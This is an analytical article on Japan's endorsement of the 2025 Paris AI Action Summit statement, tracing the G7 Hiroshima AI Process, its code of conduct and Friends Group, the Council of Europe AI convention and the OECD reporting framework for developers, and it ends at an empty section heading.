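# Japan's endorsement of the Paris AI Action Summit statement, February 2025

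## The Hiroshima AI Process before the Paris summit, 2023 to 2024

On 11 February 2025, at the AI Action Summit in Paris, Japan endorsed the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet (the Paris statement), a political text with no legal force. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) counts 62 countries and regions as signatories, including France, India and China, in its briefing slides *国際動向報告（広島AIプロセス等）* (2025). The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign.

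The signatories acknowledged the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 effort to develop rules for advanced AI that began in May 2023 under Japan's presidency of the group. MIC leads Japan's work on the process, which produced most of what Japan brought to Paris, including a code of conduct for AI developers and a group of supporting governments. It also produced the reporting framework, a public questionnaire on how developers apply the code, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) had opened four days before the statement.

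### From the Hiroshima summit to a policy framework

The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the UK and the US, and the European Union also takes part. Its leaders met in Hiroshima about half a year after the release of ChatGPT had drawn governments' attention to generative AI, which produces text, images or sound on request. In their communiqué of 20 May 2023 (reproduced on GovInfo, a US government archive), they told their ministers to set up the Hiroshima AI Process through a working group. The ministers were to hold discussions by the end of the year, in cooperation with the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an international body that runs practical AI projects. The leaders suggested topics such as governance, copyright, transparency and disinformation. They also recognised that policy instruments "may vary across G7 members". The G7 repeated this reservation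 in later texts, and it shaped much of the process's design, since the members did not plan to write one law for all their legal systems.

Fumio Kishida, then Japan's prime minister, described the Hiroshima AI Process as his own proposal in a speech in Kyoto in October 2023 (Prime Minister's Office of Japan, *Internet Governance Forum 2023*, 2023).

On 7 September 2023 the G7 digital ministers published a draft list of ten principles for developers (G7, 2023). The list had no item on training data, and the ministers promised only to "continue to consider" copyright and data protection. According to MIC's slides *広島ＡＩプロセスについて* (2023), the ministers also agreed a draft for public comment, and a consultation with interested groups followed in Kyoto on 9 October. By the end of October the list had 11 items, the last on data inputs, personal data and intellectual property.

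In the *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G-7) Nations Leaders* (2023) of 30 October, the G7 leaders welcomed the finished principles and a code of conduct that builds on them. They called on developers to commit to the code and gave ministers until the end of the year to complete a wider policy framework. The ministers endorsed that framework on 1 December (G7, 2023). Five days later, in the *Joint Statement—Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders Statement* (2023), the leaders approved it and called it "the first successful international framework" to include guiding principles and a code for advanced AI. The code was then five weeks old, so "successful" can only have referred to reaching agreement. Habuka and Socol de la Osa, in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, used a more careful phrase, "a promising signal of international alignment".

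The framework has four parts:

- **The OECD report.** The OECD's *G7 Hiroshima Process on Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)* presents the answers of G7 members to a questionnaire and captures the state of things in the first half of 2023. Among the members' shared concerns were disinformation, intellectual property, privacy and security. Among the hoped-for gains were productivity and better healthcare.
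- **The guiding principles.** These exist in two versions. One has 11 principles for organisations that develop advanced AI. The other extends the same 11, where they fit, to everyone who deploys, provides or uses such systems, and adds a twelfth on digital literacy and on sharing information about risks.
- **The code of conduct.** It takes the 11 developer principles as headings and sets out under each what a developer should do.
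- **Joint projects.** The G7 backed work with the OECD, GPAI and UNESCO, such as a "Global Challenge" to test ways of countering disinformation, and expected more from a GPAI centre that Japan was about to open in Tokyo.

### The 11 actions of the code

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* contains the detailed guidance for developers. MIC groups the principles into risk, research and development, information sharing and other duties, and the code's 11 actions fit roughly the same groups.

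Two actions concern risk. Under action 1, developers should identify, evaluate and reduce a system's dangers before release. Under action 2, they should watch for weaknesses, incidents and misuse after release. Testing should include independent outsiders and take place at several points in development. The G7 named specific risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and models that copy themselves or train other models. One suggestion for after release is a bounty scheme, in which a company pays outsiders who find and report flaws.

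Four actions fall under security and research. Developers should protect their systems against intruders and disloyal insiders (action 6), adopt watermarks or similar marks to identify AI-generated content (action 7), prioritise research on reducing risks (action 8), and help develop international technical standards (action 10). Under action 6, for example, a company should keep its model weights, the learned numbers that make a model work, in a secure environment with restricted access. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards.

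On information sharing, developers should publish what their systems can and cannot do (action 3), share information about incidents with other companies, governments and researchers (action 4), and disclose their policies for governing AI and managing its risks (action 5). Under action 3, every significant new release should come with a transparency report that includes the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find out how it fails.

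The two remaining duties are to direct advanced AI towards problems such as climate change, health and education (action 9) and to handle training data properly (action 11). Under action 11, a developer might test a model to make sure it does not reveal confidential data. The G7 usually wrote "should" for security controls and transparency reports, but action 11 has softer wording on copyright, under which organisations "are encouraged to implement appropriate safeguards".

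The code is for organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems, including foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run. Universities, public bodies and civil society groups may endorse it, as well as companies. The G7 described it as "voluntary guidance" and let each jurisdiction decide how to implement the actions. No regulator checks compliance, and there is no penalty for a breach. The document uses "must" only for states, which must respect human rights law that already binds them. The G7 also promised to develop monitoring tools, which later led to the reporting framework. *G7 agrees on AI-related guidelines at ministerial meeting*, a Japanese newspaper report carried by Asia News Network in December 2023, concluded that each G7 country would have to make its own rules because the guidelines had no legal force.

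### Why Japan preferred voluntary rules

In his Kyoto speech, Kishida argued that rules for generative AI had to reach beyond the G7 because the technology crosses borders. He also called for a "balance between promotion and regulation" and announced that his government would soon pay for computing capacity, the development of foundation models and the adoption of AI by small firms. Binding rules could have worked against that spending. MIC stressed interoperability in its 2023 slides, meaning that national rules may differ as long as they rest on shared principles, so that a company that meets one country's rules does not have to start again for the next.

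Ichikawa (2025), a professor at Hitotsubashi University, argues that Japan's preference for "soft law" (non-binding guidelines that firms are expected to heed) predates ChatGPT and goes back at least to guidelines from January 2022. In *Norms in New Technological Domains*, a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, Ichikawa attributes the preference partly to the legal system, in which precautionary regulation is hard to enact and statutes are slow to change as technology develops. Japanese companies also tend to follow government guidance without compulsion.

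Ichikawa also offers a cultural explanation, in which Shinto, Buddhism and friendly fictional robots have left the Japanese public less afraid of future AI than people in the West. This is the weakest part of the case, because it rests on broad contrasts between civilisations. Ichikawa's count of governance-related sentences in national AI strategies is stronger evidence. They make up 2.5 per cent of Japan's 2022 strategy, 24 per cent of the British strategy of 2021 and 65 per cent of an EU white paper of 2020. The EU figure probably exaggerates the gap, since a policy white paper devotes more space to governance than a plan for research and industry does. The British strategy is a fairer comparison, and its share is still nearly ten times Japan's.

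According to Ichikawa, the Japanese government recognised that it could not set standards through market power, as the US can, or drive global standardisation, as the EU does, but that it could get both to agree on core principles without changing their domestic rules. Japan was well placed to try because it was fairly neutral and the only Asian member of the G7. Ichikawa even says that Japan's governance strategy focuses more on interoperability than on reducing AI risks at home.

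In February 2024 a project team of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party proposed an alternative to the voluntary approach, outlining a bill that would have required developers of advanced AI to notify and report to the government. Ichikawa thinks the party mainly wanted to avoid criticism for having inadequate laws if advanced AI caused trouble somewhere in the world. In April 2024 the government issued its AI Guidelines for Business, which follow the code of conduct and are also non-binding.

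Ichikawa concedes that guidelines often fail to reach small and medium-sized firms and that malicious actors will ignore them. If soft law works in Japan because Japanese companies are used to following their government's advice, its success there gives little reason to expect that the American and Chinese companies that build most of the leading models would also follow guidelines.

### The Friends Group

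Japan then sought supporters outside the G7. On 2 May 2024, at a side event of the OECD's ministerial meeting in Paris, Kishida launched the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group with 49 countries and regions (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, 2024). The founding members included all the G7 countries, among them the US and the UK, as well as India, South Korea, Singapore, Mexico, Australia and the United Arab Emirates. The group's purpose is to support the Hiroshima AI Process, which the Paris statement acknowledged nine months later.

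The EU and its 27 member states account for 28 of the 49 entries, so the total overstates how global the group was. Neither China, Brazil nor any African country had joined.

Members of the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group take on few obligations. In *Speech by Prime Minister KISHIDA Fumio at the Generative AI Side Event*, Kishida (2024) called the group "a voluntary framework of countries supporting the spirit" of the process, and MIC uses the same definition. He said that members would work together to implement the guiding principles and the code, but he set no deadline and announced no requirement for national reports or legislation. *Australia joins Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group*, from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, likewise describes the principles as voluntary and consistent with policies that Australia already had. The group had grown to 66 countries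 and regions by March 2026, according to its action plan (Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, 2026). Because the few obligations made it easy to join, the number of members is poor evidence of what any of them does.

### Bletchley and Seoul

While the G7 was working on its code, the UK began a separate series of government summits on AI. They took place at Bletchley Park in November 2023, in Seoul in May 2024, in Paris in February 2025 and in New Delhi in February 2026.

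The Bletchley meeting, on 1 and 2 November 2023, was about the safety of the most capable ("frontier") AI models. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), the countries present agreed on a declaration that recognised both the opportunities and the risks of AI and the need to act together on safety. China, Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria attended, so the summit brought in governments that the Hiroshima AI Process had not included. Kishida took part online and, according to The Japan Times (2023), referred to the G7 leaders' statement on the process, issued three days earlier.

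Takuo Komori, a parliamentary vice-minister, attended in person for MIC. MIC's *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, KOMORI Takuo's Participation* (2023) records that he told the ministers' session about VoiceTra, a Japanese speech-translation app. His choice of topic at a meeting about dangerous models fits Ichikawa's picture of a government more interested in using AI than in fearing it. In separate talks with British, Italian, American and Australian representatives, Komori discussed how to advance the Hiroshima AI Process.

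The Bletchley summit led the UK and the US to set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that study and test advanced models. Japan announced its own the following month, and it opened in February 2024.

South Korea and the UK co-hosted the next summit. At its online leaders' session on 21 May 2024, participants issued the Seoul Declaration, with an annex on cooperation in AI safety science. In *AI Seoul Summit Leaders' Session, Video Message by KISHIDA Fumio*, Kishida (2024) called the two tracks "complementary" and argued that developers would need the international discussion of safety to put the code of conduct into practice. He promised that the new institute would work on "interoperable safety evaluation methodologies", extending Japan's usual aim of interoperability from rules to testing. He also pointed out that every country at the session already belonged to the Friends Group. The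 session was small, and the same would not have been true at Bletchley.

### A statement, a code and a treaty

Three kinds of document met in Paris in February 2025, and press reports about countries "signing" can easily blur them.

The Paris statement is a political declaration by governments, like the Bletchley and Seoul declarations. A government that signs it publicly endorses the text but takes on no legal duty. It may lose some credibility if it breaks with the statement.

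The code of conduct is for organisations that build AI. Governments wrote it and can promote it, but each company decides whether to follow it. Japan's signature on the Paris statement therefore placed no new obligation on any Japanese developer.

The Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI and human rights, democracy and the rule of law (the AI convention) is a treaty, so it can create law. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 European states, separate from the EU, and Japan is an observer there. Parties to the convention must ensure that activities involving AI systems are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and must have measures for assessing and reducing risks to them. According to MIC, the US, the UK and the EU signed on the day it opened for signature, 5 September 2024, and Japan signed on 11 February 2025, during the Paris summit.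 Signing is only a first step, because the convention needs five ratifications, three of them from Council of Europe members, to enter into force, and it binds only the states that ratify it.

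## What Japan signed in Paris, and why the US and UK declined

France and India co-chaired the Paris summit on 10 and 11 February 2025, and the statement came out on the second day. It is about two pages long and has six numbered paragraphs. The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published the text with an alphabetical list of signatories, on which Japan is 26th.

### The six paragraphs

The first two paragraphs are mostly preamble. The participants called AI "a major paradigm shift", tied their work to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals and favoured open AI models, as far as national rules allow. They also said it was urgent to help developing countries build their own AI capacity.

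Paragraph 3 is the longest and contains the six priorities:

- wider access to AI, to reduce digital divides
- AI that is open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy
- innovation, without concentration of the market in a few firms
- good effects on work and labour markets
- AI that is sustainable "for people and the planet"
- international cooperation on governance

None of the six has a target or a date. Three initiatives follow, which varied considerably in how far along they were in February 2025.

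The most developed initiative was a "Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator", meant to support projects that serve the public with data, computing power, money and technical help. The French president's office, the Élysée, listed nine founding members in a footnote to its version of the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025): Kenya, Germany, Chile, Finland, Slovenia, France, Nigeria, Morocco and India. Japan was not among them. At the summit, the initiative became Current AI, a foundation with an announced endowment of $400 million.

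A government could sign the statement without joining the platform. Italy signed after reserving the right to decide later whether to join. It explained in a note annexed to the Council of the European Union's *END OF WRITTEN PROCEDURE* (2025) that "there are not enough details about it available to date".

The signatories said they had discussed energy and welcomed an observatory run with the International Energy Agency. The agency's head, Fatih Birol, announced in Paris that the observatory would open on 10 April and gather data on AI's electricity needs, according to Climate Action. The signatories only had to approve of the agency's work. On jobs, they "recognize the need" to learn more about AI's effects on employment through a network of observatories, but the text gives no budget, opening date or list of members for it.

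In paragraph 4, on governance, the signatories called for a "global reflection" on a long list of questions, from safety and humanitarian law to linguistic diversity and intellectual property. They also reaffirmed a commitment to start two UN bodies, a Global Dialogue on AI governance and an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. UN members had made that commitment in the Global Digital Compact in September 2024. The General Assembly settled the terms of reference for both bodies by consensus in August 2025, according to *AI Diplomacy*, by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

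The statement addresses safety in the three sentences of paragraph 5. The signatories linked the benefits of AI to "advancing Trust and Safety", called the Bletchley and Seoul summits "essential in progressing international cooperation on AI safety", and noted the voluntary commitments launched there. They promised to "keep addressing" the risks of AI to information integrity and to continue work on transparency. The text contains nothing on testing frontier models or on the AI safety institutes that Japan and others had set up after Bletchley.

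Paragraph 6 lists upcoming events, including a summit in Kigali and the 2025 World AI Conference. It does not mention the Friends Group meeting that Japan was to host in Tokyo sixteen days later.

The statement covers only civil uses of AI, so Japan's endorsement did not extend to military AI. A footnote in the Élysée's version sets this limit, "in line with the approach of previous Summits", but Canada's web page omits the footnotes.

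That leaves signatories with very little to do. They would keep working on disinformation and transparency, and would support two UN bodies they had already agreed to support. They have no duty to report, and no body reviews their progress. The EU's member states, which had to authorise the European Commission to endorse the text for the Union, treated it as an "NBI", apparently short for non-binding instrument. Japan could meet the transparency promise by continuing the Hiroshima AI Process, whose reporting framework was then four days old.

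### The clause on the Hiroshima AI Process

The signatories mentioned the Hiroshima AI Process once, in the first sentence of paragraph 3. They acknowledged "existing multilateral initiatives on AI" and, near the end of the list, named "the G7 including the Hiroshima AI Process and G20".

The list has nine entries. The first seven are the UN General Assembly's resolutions on AI, the Global Digital Compact, UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, the African Union's AI strategy, and the work of the OECD, the Council of Europe and the EU. The eighth covers the G7's work, and the Hiroshima AI Process is the only part of that work it names.

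Signing the statement meant acknowledging the initiative, without having to join it or promise to apply it. China, Brazil and South Africa all signed, but none of them was on the Friends Group membership list of Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications in November 2025. The clause was useful to Japan in one way, because it put the name of a G7 project into a text that governments well outside the G7's usual circle had accepted.

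The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), a draft dated 7 February, already contains the clause in identical words. That draft was a revision with only "a minor update in the title", so the clause was very probably in the version that EU member states had approved on the evening of 6 February. If so, it predates the launch of the reporting framework and cannot have been a response to it. Neither version shows who asked for the clause.

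Only one sentence of substance changed between the draft and the final text, and the change slightly weakened what the signatories endorsed. In paragraph 4 of the draft, the participants said that they had "worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance". In the final version, they only took note of discussions in other forums. *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* describes how a group of 29 states, 6 international organisations, 7 technology companies and 10 civil society organisations met for seven months to produce the mapping. Singh, an Indian official, and Verdier, a French official, co-chaired the group and issued the document under their own names.

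MIC's summary of the Paris statement gives the Hiroshima AI Process much more prominence than the original does. The ministry condensed the text into six bullet points on a slide for a Japanese expert panel in December 2025. In one, the ministry describes the statement as building on (*fumaeru*, which can also mean "taking into account") existing multilateral efforts "such as the Hiroshima AI Process and UN bodies". This puts Hiroshima before the UN, reversing the original order, and leaves out the names of UNESCO, the African Union and the others. "Building on" is also somewhat warmer than the original's "acknowledging". None of this is false, and a ministry may be expected to point out its own project to a domestic audience, but a reader who saw only the slide would think the process far more central to the statement than it is.

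### Japan's delegation

Japan sent Matsumoto Hisashi, parliamentary vice-minister for foreign affairs, and Imagawa Takuo, MIC's vice-minister for international affairs. By MIC's count, 31 countries sent a president, a prime minister or one of their deputies. Canadian Prime Minister Justin Trudeau and Chinese Vice-Premier Zhang Guoqing attended. MIC lists no Japanese speaker for the leaders' session on 11 February, where the listed speakers included Macron, Modi, US Vice-President JD Vance and the head of the South Korean internet company Naver.

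Matsumoto held the same rank as Komori, who had gone to Bletchley for MIC. But Kishida, as prime minister, had also joined the Bletchley and Seoul summits by video, and MIC's account of Paris includes no such contribution from his successor, Ishiba Shigeru.

The Japanese government has said little about why it signed the statement. *Press Releases Archive February 2025* (2025), from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has two entries on Matsumoto's trip, dated 12 and 14 February, whose titles mention the summit meetings and the visit to France but not the statement. The ministry says on its AI diplomacy page that Japan joined all four AI summits because it wanted to take part in international talks on how to govern AI. That is a reason for attending, but neither that page nor MIC's slides give a reason for signing this text.

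### Why the number of signatories varies

Published totals run from 58 to 73, depending on what the counter included and when.

Canada's list has 58 countries, plus the EU and the African Union Commission. The Élysée's list of 11 February has 73 entries, but Estonia appears twice and the last 15 are organisations, which leaves 57 countries. The fifty-eighth, Cambodia, is only on Canada's list. The organisations include public bodies such as the UN and the OECD, research institutes, campaign groups and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models.

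The press figures are a little higher. Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit* gives 61 countries, and Climate Action adds the EU and the African Union Commission to the same 61, for a total of 63. HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gives 64. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Paris Summit launches platform to address digital divides* mentions 60 signatories "so far", which suggests that governments were still signing as reporters wrote. MIC's figure of 62 "countries and regions" includes the EU. The other 61 could be the countries in the press counts, but this is a guess because MIC did not publish the names.

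The differences do not affect Japan, which is on both published lists. All 27 EU members signed, making up nearly half of the 58 countries on Canada's list. About 90 governments attended the summit, according to MIC. If so, about 30 besides the US and the UK also stayed off the list, with far less publicity.

### The British and American refusals

Newspapers usually reported the two refusals together, but only one of the two governments gave reasons.

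Britain at first gave only a general reason for not signing. On 11 February, Reuters quoted a spokesperson for the prime minister, Keir Starmer, as saying that Britain would only sign up to "initiatives that are in the UK's national interest". The spokesperson added that talks were continuing and that Britain was joining other initiatives. The government then said more specifically that the declaration offered too little practical detail on global governance and did not adequately address AI's effect on national security.

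The first complaint is accurate, since paragraph 4 consists largely of recognising, underlining and taking note. But it is a less obvious reason for refusing to sign, because a vague text commits a signatory to nothing. The second complaint also has some merit. The statement covered only civil uses of AI, which excluded military ones, but according to the statement, earlier summits had the same restriction, including the one Britain hosted. National security is wider than military use, though. A terrorist who misuses a commercial model is a security problem within the civil sphere, and the statement does not address that. Jeni Tennison, who runs the British non-profit Connected by Data, suspected a simpler motive, telling Computer Weekly it was unclear whether Britain objected to any part of the text or was "simply trying to stay on the good side of Trump and US investors".

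According to Reuters, the American government "did not immediately explain" its decision. Many readers took Vance's speech to the leaders' session as the explanation. VOV World (2025), the international service of Vietnam's state radio, introduced a passage from it with the words "Explaining the US's decision". In the speech, Vance warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". He also objected to foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, promised to keep American AI free of "ideological bias", and criticised cooperation with China.

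The broadcaster made that link. In the passage itself, Vance said that America wanted to work with the other countries present and needed international rules that "foster the creation of AI technology". The quoted remarks are about regulation, particularly European regulation, whereas the Paris statement regulates nothing. Still, the speech makes the refusal unsurprising. The administration disliked working with China on AI, so it had little reason to sign a statement that China had also signed, and Tennison thought words such as "inclusive" and "sustainable" would have been enough to put it off. These are reasonable inferences about a government three weeks into office, but they are not its stated reason.

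The US and UK had both backed the Hiroshima AI Process since 2023, and MIC still listed them in the Friends Group in November 2025, nine months after the summit. They had also co-sponsored the UN resolutions listed first in paragraph 3. Their refusal to sign was therefore not a rejection of the Process, and they are unlikely to have objected to the clause that mattered most to Japan.

### The complaint about safety

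Other critics thought the statement was too weak. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, complained that it did not take forward either the aim of safe, trustworthy AI or the safety commitments of earlier summits. She added that it contained no tools for holding technology companies accountable for harm. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity".

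MIC's officials noted the same change in their slides, without complaint. They had the impression that the focus had shifted from "safety" to "opportunity", meaning innovation, research and investment.

The organisers' side of the argument has to be inferred mostly from their plans for the event, which included safety as one subject among several. The *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* promised five work tracks and "a unique, inclusive approach", and Macron's foreword emphasised AI's potential to speed up the growth of knowledge. One track, on trust in AI, was to include discussion of the first *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review that governments had commissioned after Bletchley and that came out in late January. Singh and Verdier's working group also covered safety frameworks.

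Others defended that choice more openly. eTrade for all, a partnership that helps developing countries with digital trade, conceded that the statement was "more modest" than its predecessors but welcomed the end of the Bletchley summit's focus on risk. Mike Bracken of the consultancy Public Digital told Computer Weekly that the new institutions and their funding were "far more important than the communique".

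Marcus objected to what governments had agreed on safety, and Bracken's point about the institutions, which may well be right, does not answer that. The text supports this objection. Paragraph 5 contains praise for past work and two promises to continue, neither of which concerns the dangerous capabilities that governments had met at Bletchley to discuss. Japan therefore endorsed a text that added nothing to the safety commitments it had already made in Seoul.

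### The AI convention

On the same day, 11 February, Japan also signed the Council of Europe's AI convention, which, unlike the summit statement, could eventually bind it. Canada signed as well. According to the programme in the Council of Europe's *African engagement in global AI governance* (2025), the signing ceremony began at one o'clock at the organisation's Paris office. A workshop on Africa's role in AI governance followed, with Matsumoto scheduled to speak second and Imagawa on the panel beside ministers from Egypt and Madagascar. One of the workshop's aims was to encourage African countries to join the convention.

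The Council of Europe (2025) counted eleven earlier signatories to the treaty, including the US and the UK. Japan therefore joined them on the treaty the same day it endorsed the summit statement they declined. However, the US signed the treaty under the Biden administration, so its signature shows little about the policy of the government that Vance represented.

Japan had taken part in the negotiations as an observer since they began in 2022. According to an April 2025 summary by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, a party must apply principles such as human dignity, transparency, equality and privacy to activities involving AI, and take stronger measures where the risk is greater. It must ensure that people whose rights an AI system has violated have an effective remedy, including records of how the system works and an authority to which they can complain. It must also set up or designate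 an impartial oversight body with adequate powers, expertise and resources.

These duties apply in full only to public authorities and to private bodies acting for them. For other companies, each party chooses between applying the convention's provisions and taking "other appropriate measures", and must declare its choice. The convention does not cover national defence. The choice over companies could suit Japan, whose government prefers guidelines to statutes for AI developers. Before ratifying, Japan would have to consider whether guidelines alone would count as appropriate measures.

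Japan had not ratified the convention by June 2026. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, which by then included an Albanian signature of 15 June, lists Japan's signature but no ratification. The EU ratified on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), but the database lists no date of entry into force, even for the EU. The convention needs five ratifications, including three from member states of the Council of Europe, and takes effect no sooner than three months after the fifth. The EU's ratification counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member state.

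## The reporting framework, from its launch on 7 February 2025 to version 2.0

The OECD launched the reporting framework on 7 February 2025 at its headquarters in Paris. MIC describes the launch as a side event of the AI Action Summit, whose main sessions began three days later. The G7 had agreed on the framework's questions and rules in December 2024, independently of the Paris statement, and the launch would presumably have gone ahead even if no government had signed anything at the summit.

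### From mandate to questionnaire

The mandate for the reporting framework came from G7 ministers, who met in Trento on 15 March 2024 under Italy's presidency. The code of conduct was then four and a half months old, and the G7 had no way to find out whether companies followed it. The ministers promised to introduce "appropriate tools and mechanisms for monitoring the application of the Code of Conduct", according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a collection of documents from the non-profit Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP). The monitoring would cover only organisations that voluntarily committed to the code.

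At the G7's request, the OECD drafted a questionnaire for the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP). *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025) lists 17 organisations that helped to shape it. Most were companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral AI, NEC and NTT. Many of the future respondents therefore helped to write the questions.

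Twenty organisations from ten countries tested the draft between 9 July and 6 September 2024. They included large technology companies, start-ups, universities and firms that specialise in AI auditing, according to the *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). Japan, the US and the UK were among the ten countries, but France and Italy were not, even though Italy was running the process that year. After hearing the results on 18 September, the G7 planned for the OECD to compare the draft with other reporting schemes to avoid duplication, look for ways to shorten the text, build an online form and propose a brand for participants.

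The G7 agreed on the final questionnaire and operating procedure at the end of 2024. MIC's *Finalization of the "Reporting Framework" for the International Code of Conduct* (2024), dated 26 December, gives February 2025 as the earliest launch date.

### How an organisation reports

An organisation may report if it is based in a country that belongs to the OECD or GPAI or adheres to the OECD's AI principles. China meets none of these conditions, so Chinese developers cannot take part.

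The original version had 39 questions in seven sections. In the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, each section heading gives the numbers of the code's actions that the section covers.

| Section | Questions | What the organisation describes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Risk identification and evaluation | 8 | How it defines, finds and tests for risks |
| 2. Risk management and information security | 8 | How it reduces risks and protects data, copyright and model weights |
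| 3. Transparency reporting | 5 | What it publishes about its systems and their training data |
| 4. Governance and incident management | 8 | Who is responsible, how staff are trained, what happens after an incident |
| 5. Content authentication | 2 | How users can recognise an AI system and its output |
| 6. Safety research and investment | 4 | Its research on safety and on social and environmental risks |
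| 7. Human and global interests | 4 | Its work on education, the environment and development goals |

Many of the 39 questions have several parts, which adds to the work of answering them. One question on information security has five sub-questions, ranging from model weights to disloyal insiders. Almost all the answers were free text.

The organisation must answer every question and attest that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge. The OECD's secretariat then checks that the organisation is in an eligible country, that no answer is missing and that the links work, but not whether the answers are true. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* sets out these rules and warns that a listing neither endorses an organisation's practices nor certifies that it complies with the code. The OECD publishes each report in full and displays the organisation's name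 and logo.

Organisations must report again at least every 12 months. The OECD may remove those that do not, that give inaccurate information, or that act against their own reports. It does not examine the substance of reports, so somebody else would first have to discover either of the last two problems.

### One question in a Japanese report

Preferred Networks, a Japanese company that develops the PLaMo language models, published its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* on 11 April 2025. Question 1c covers how an organisation tests, for example through red-teaming, whether a system is fit to leave development. The company answered in one sentence that it was "considering implementing red team testing for our LLM [large language model] products".

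That is a candid answer from a company that already had a language model on the market. Later, however, under question 1f, the company wrote that an external organisation will do the red-teaming. Under 2e, on copyright, and 2h, on vulnerabilities, it reported that red-teaming takes place "as necessary". The answers may be consistent if Preferred Networks already tested other products this way and was still deciding about its language models. They may also come from different people who did not consult each other. Readers cannot tell which, and they cannot look up the test results because the company stated under 3a that it discloses them only when a contract requires it.

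Other answers are easier to check. When asked about training data (3d), Preferred Networks linked to a blog post, a research paper and a download page for its PLaMo 100B model, so anyone can judge how much they reveal. The company gave no link to its internal "AI Quality Guidelines", on which several other answers rest, and outsiders can't test its statement that it had never had an incident involving advanced AI. Its unflattering answers, such as the admission that it had no reward scheme for people who report flaws, are probably the most reliable, since a company has little reason to make those up.

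The report would easily have passed the OECD's three checks. It is complete and has links where the company chose to provide them.

### The first round

At the launch, the OECD invited organisations to send in their first reports by 15 April 2025 and named 13 companies that had already pledged to complete the questionnaire. Seven were Japanese: Fujitsu, KDDI, NEC, NTT, Preferred Networks, Rakuten and SoftBank. MIC's *Launch of the "Reporting Framework" for the International Code of Conduct* (2025) lists the same seven. The other six were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce.

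All 13 kept their word, although Amazon's report did not appear until 31 October. The other 12 were among the 19 organisations whose reports the OECD published in April. The remaining seven included the Canadian telecoms company TELUS, the Israeli developer AI21 and Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea.

Growth was slow after that. Five more organisations had reported by November 2025, including Hitachi and the Japanese AI company ABEJA, bringing the total to 24. Nine of the 24 were Japanese and seven were American. Eighteen had at least 250 employees and three had fewer than ten, according to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study by the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology. The Indian company Infosys became the 25th on 29 December, and the total was still 25 in May 2026.

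### What researchers found in the reports

The OECD published its own analysis in September 2025. In *How are AI developers managing risks?*, Perset and Fialho Esposito used the reports of 20 organisations to describe their practices in each of the seven areas. They called their results preliminary.

Larger technology companies paid more attention to society-wide risks and described more advanced evaluation methods, according to the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, a summary of the analysis. Some developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds at which they would add safeguards. Companies that sell to consumers tended to publish documents about their models, while those that sell to other businesses disclosed information mainly through contracts, as Preferred Networks does. Most organisations told users when AI was involved, but few outside the largest firms used watermarks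 or similar technical marks, which action 7 of the code covers.

This evidence consists of what organisations wrote about themselves. The OECD (2025) went further in its press release, saying that leading developers "are taking significant steps to make their systems more robust and secure". That may well be true, but the reports were not verified, so an analysis of them cannot establish it.

Ema, of the University of Tokyo, and colleagues from two other Japanese universities asked why companies took part and how they found the experience. In April and May 2025 they interviewed staff online from 11 of the first 19 organisations, for 30 to 45 minutes per company. They spoke mostly to the people who had drafted the reports, and promised them anonymity. All seven Japanese companies agreed, as did Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce. The researchers could not arrange interviews with the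 other eight, including Anthropic and several of the smallest organisations, so the results mainly reflect large firms that had chosen to report.

The interviewees had written for different audiences, which Ema and colleagues sort into five groups: international bodies, national policymakers, business partners, the general public and the company's own staff. Many valued writing for staff, because filling in the form had made departments talk to one another, though several Japanese companies found that coordination hard. Interviewees were also unsure what some questions meant, including whether to describe one model or the whole company's policy, and whether a firm that both builds and uses AI should answer as a developer or as a user. One company submitted about 10 pages and another about 60.

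In November 2025 the researchers turned what they had learned into a guide for new participants, *Transparency Report for AI Governance Handbook* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025), which includes short accounts by some of the companies. KDDI gave the questions to a generative AI model, which drafted answers from public sources "within seconds", and staff then checked them. This makes reporting quick, but it also suggests that much of such a report repeats what the company had already published. Having that information in one place is still of some use.

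### Criticism and replies

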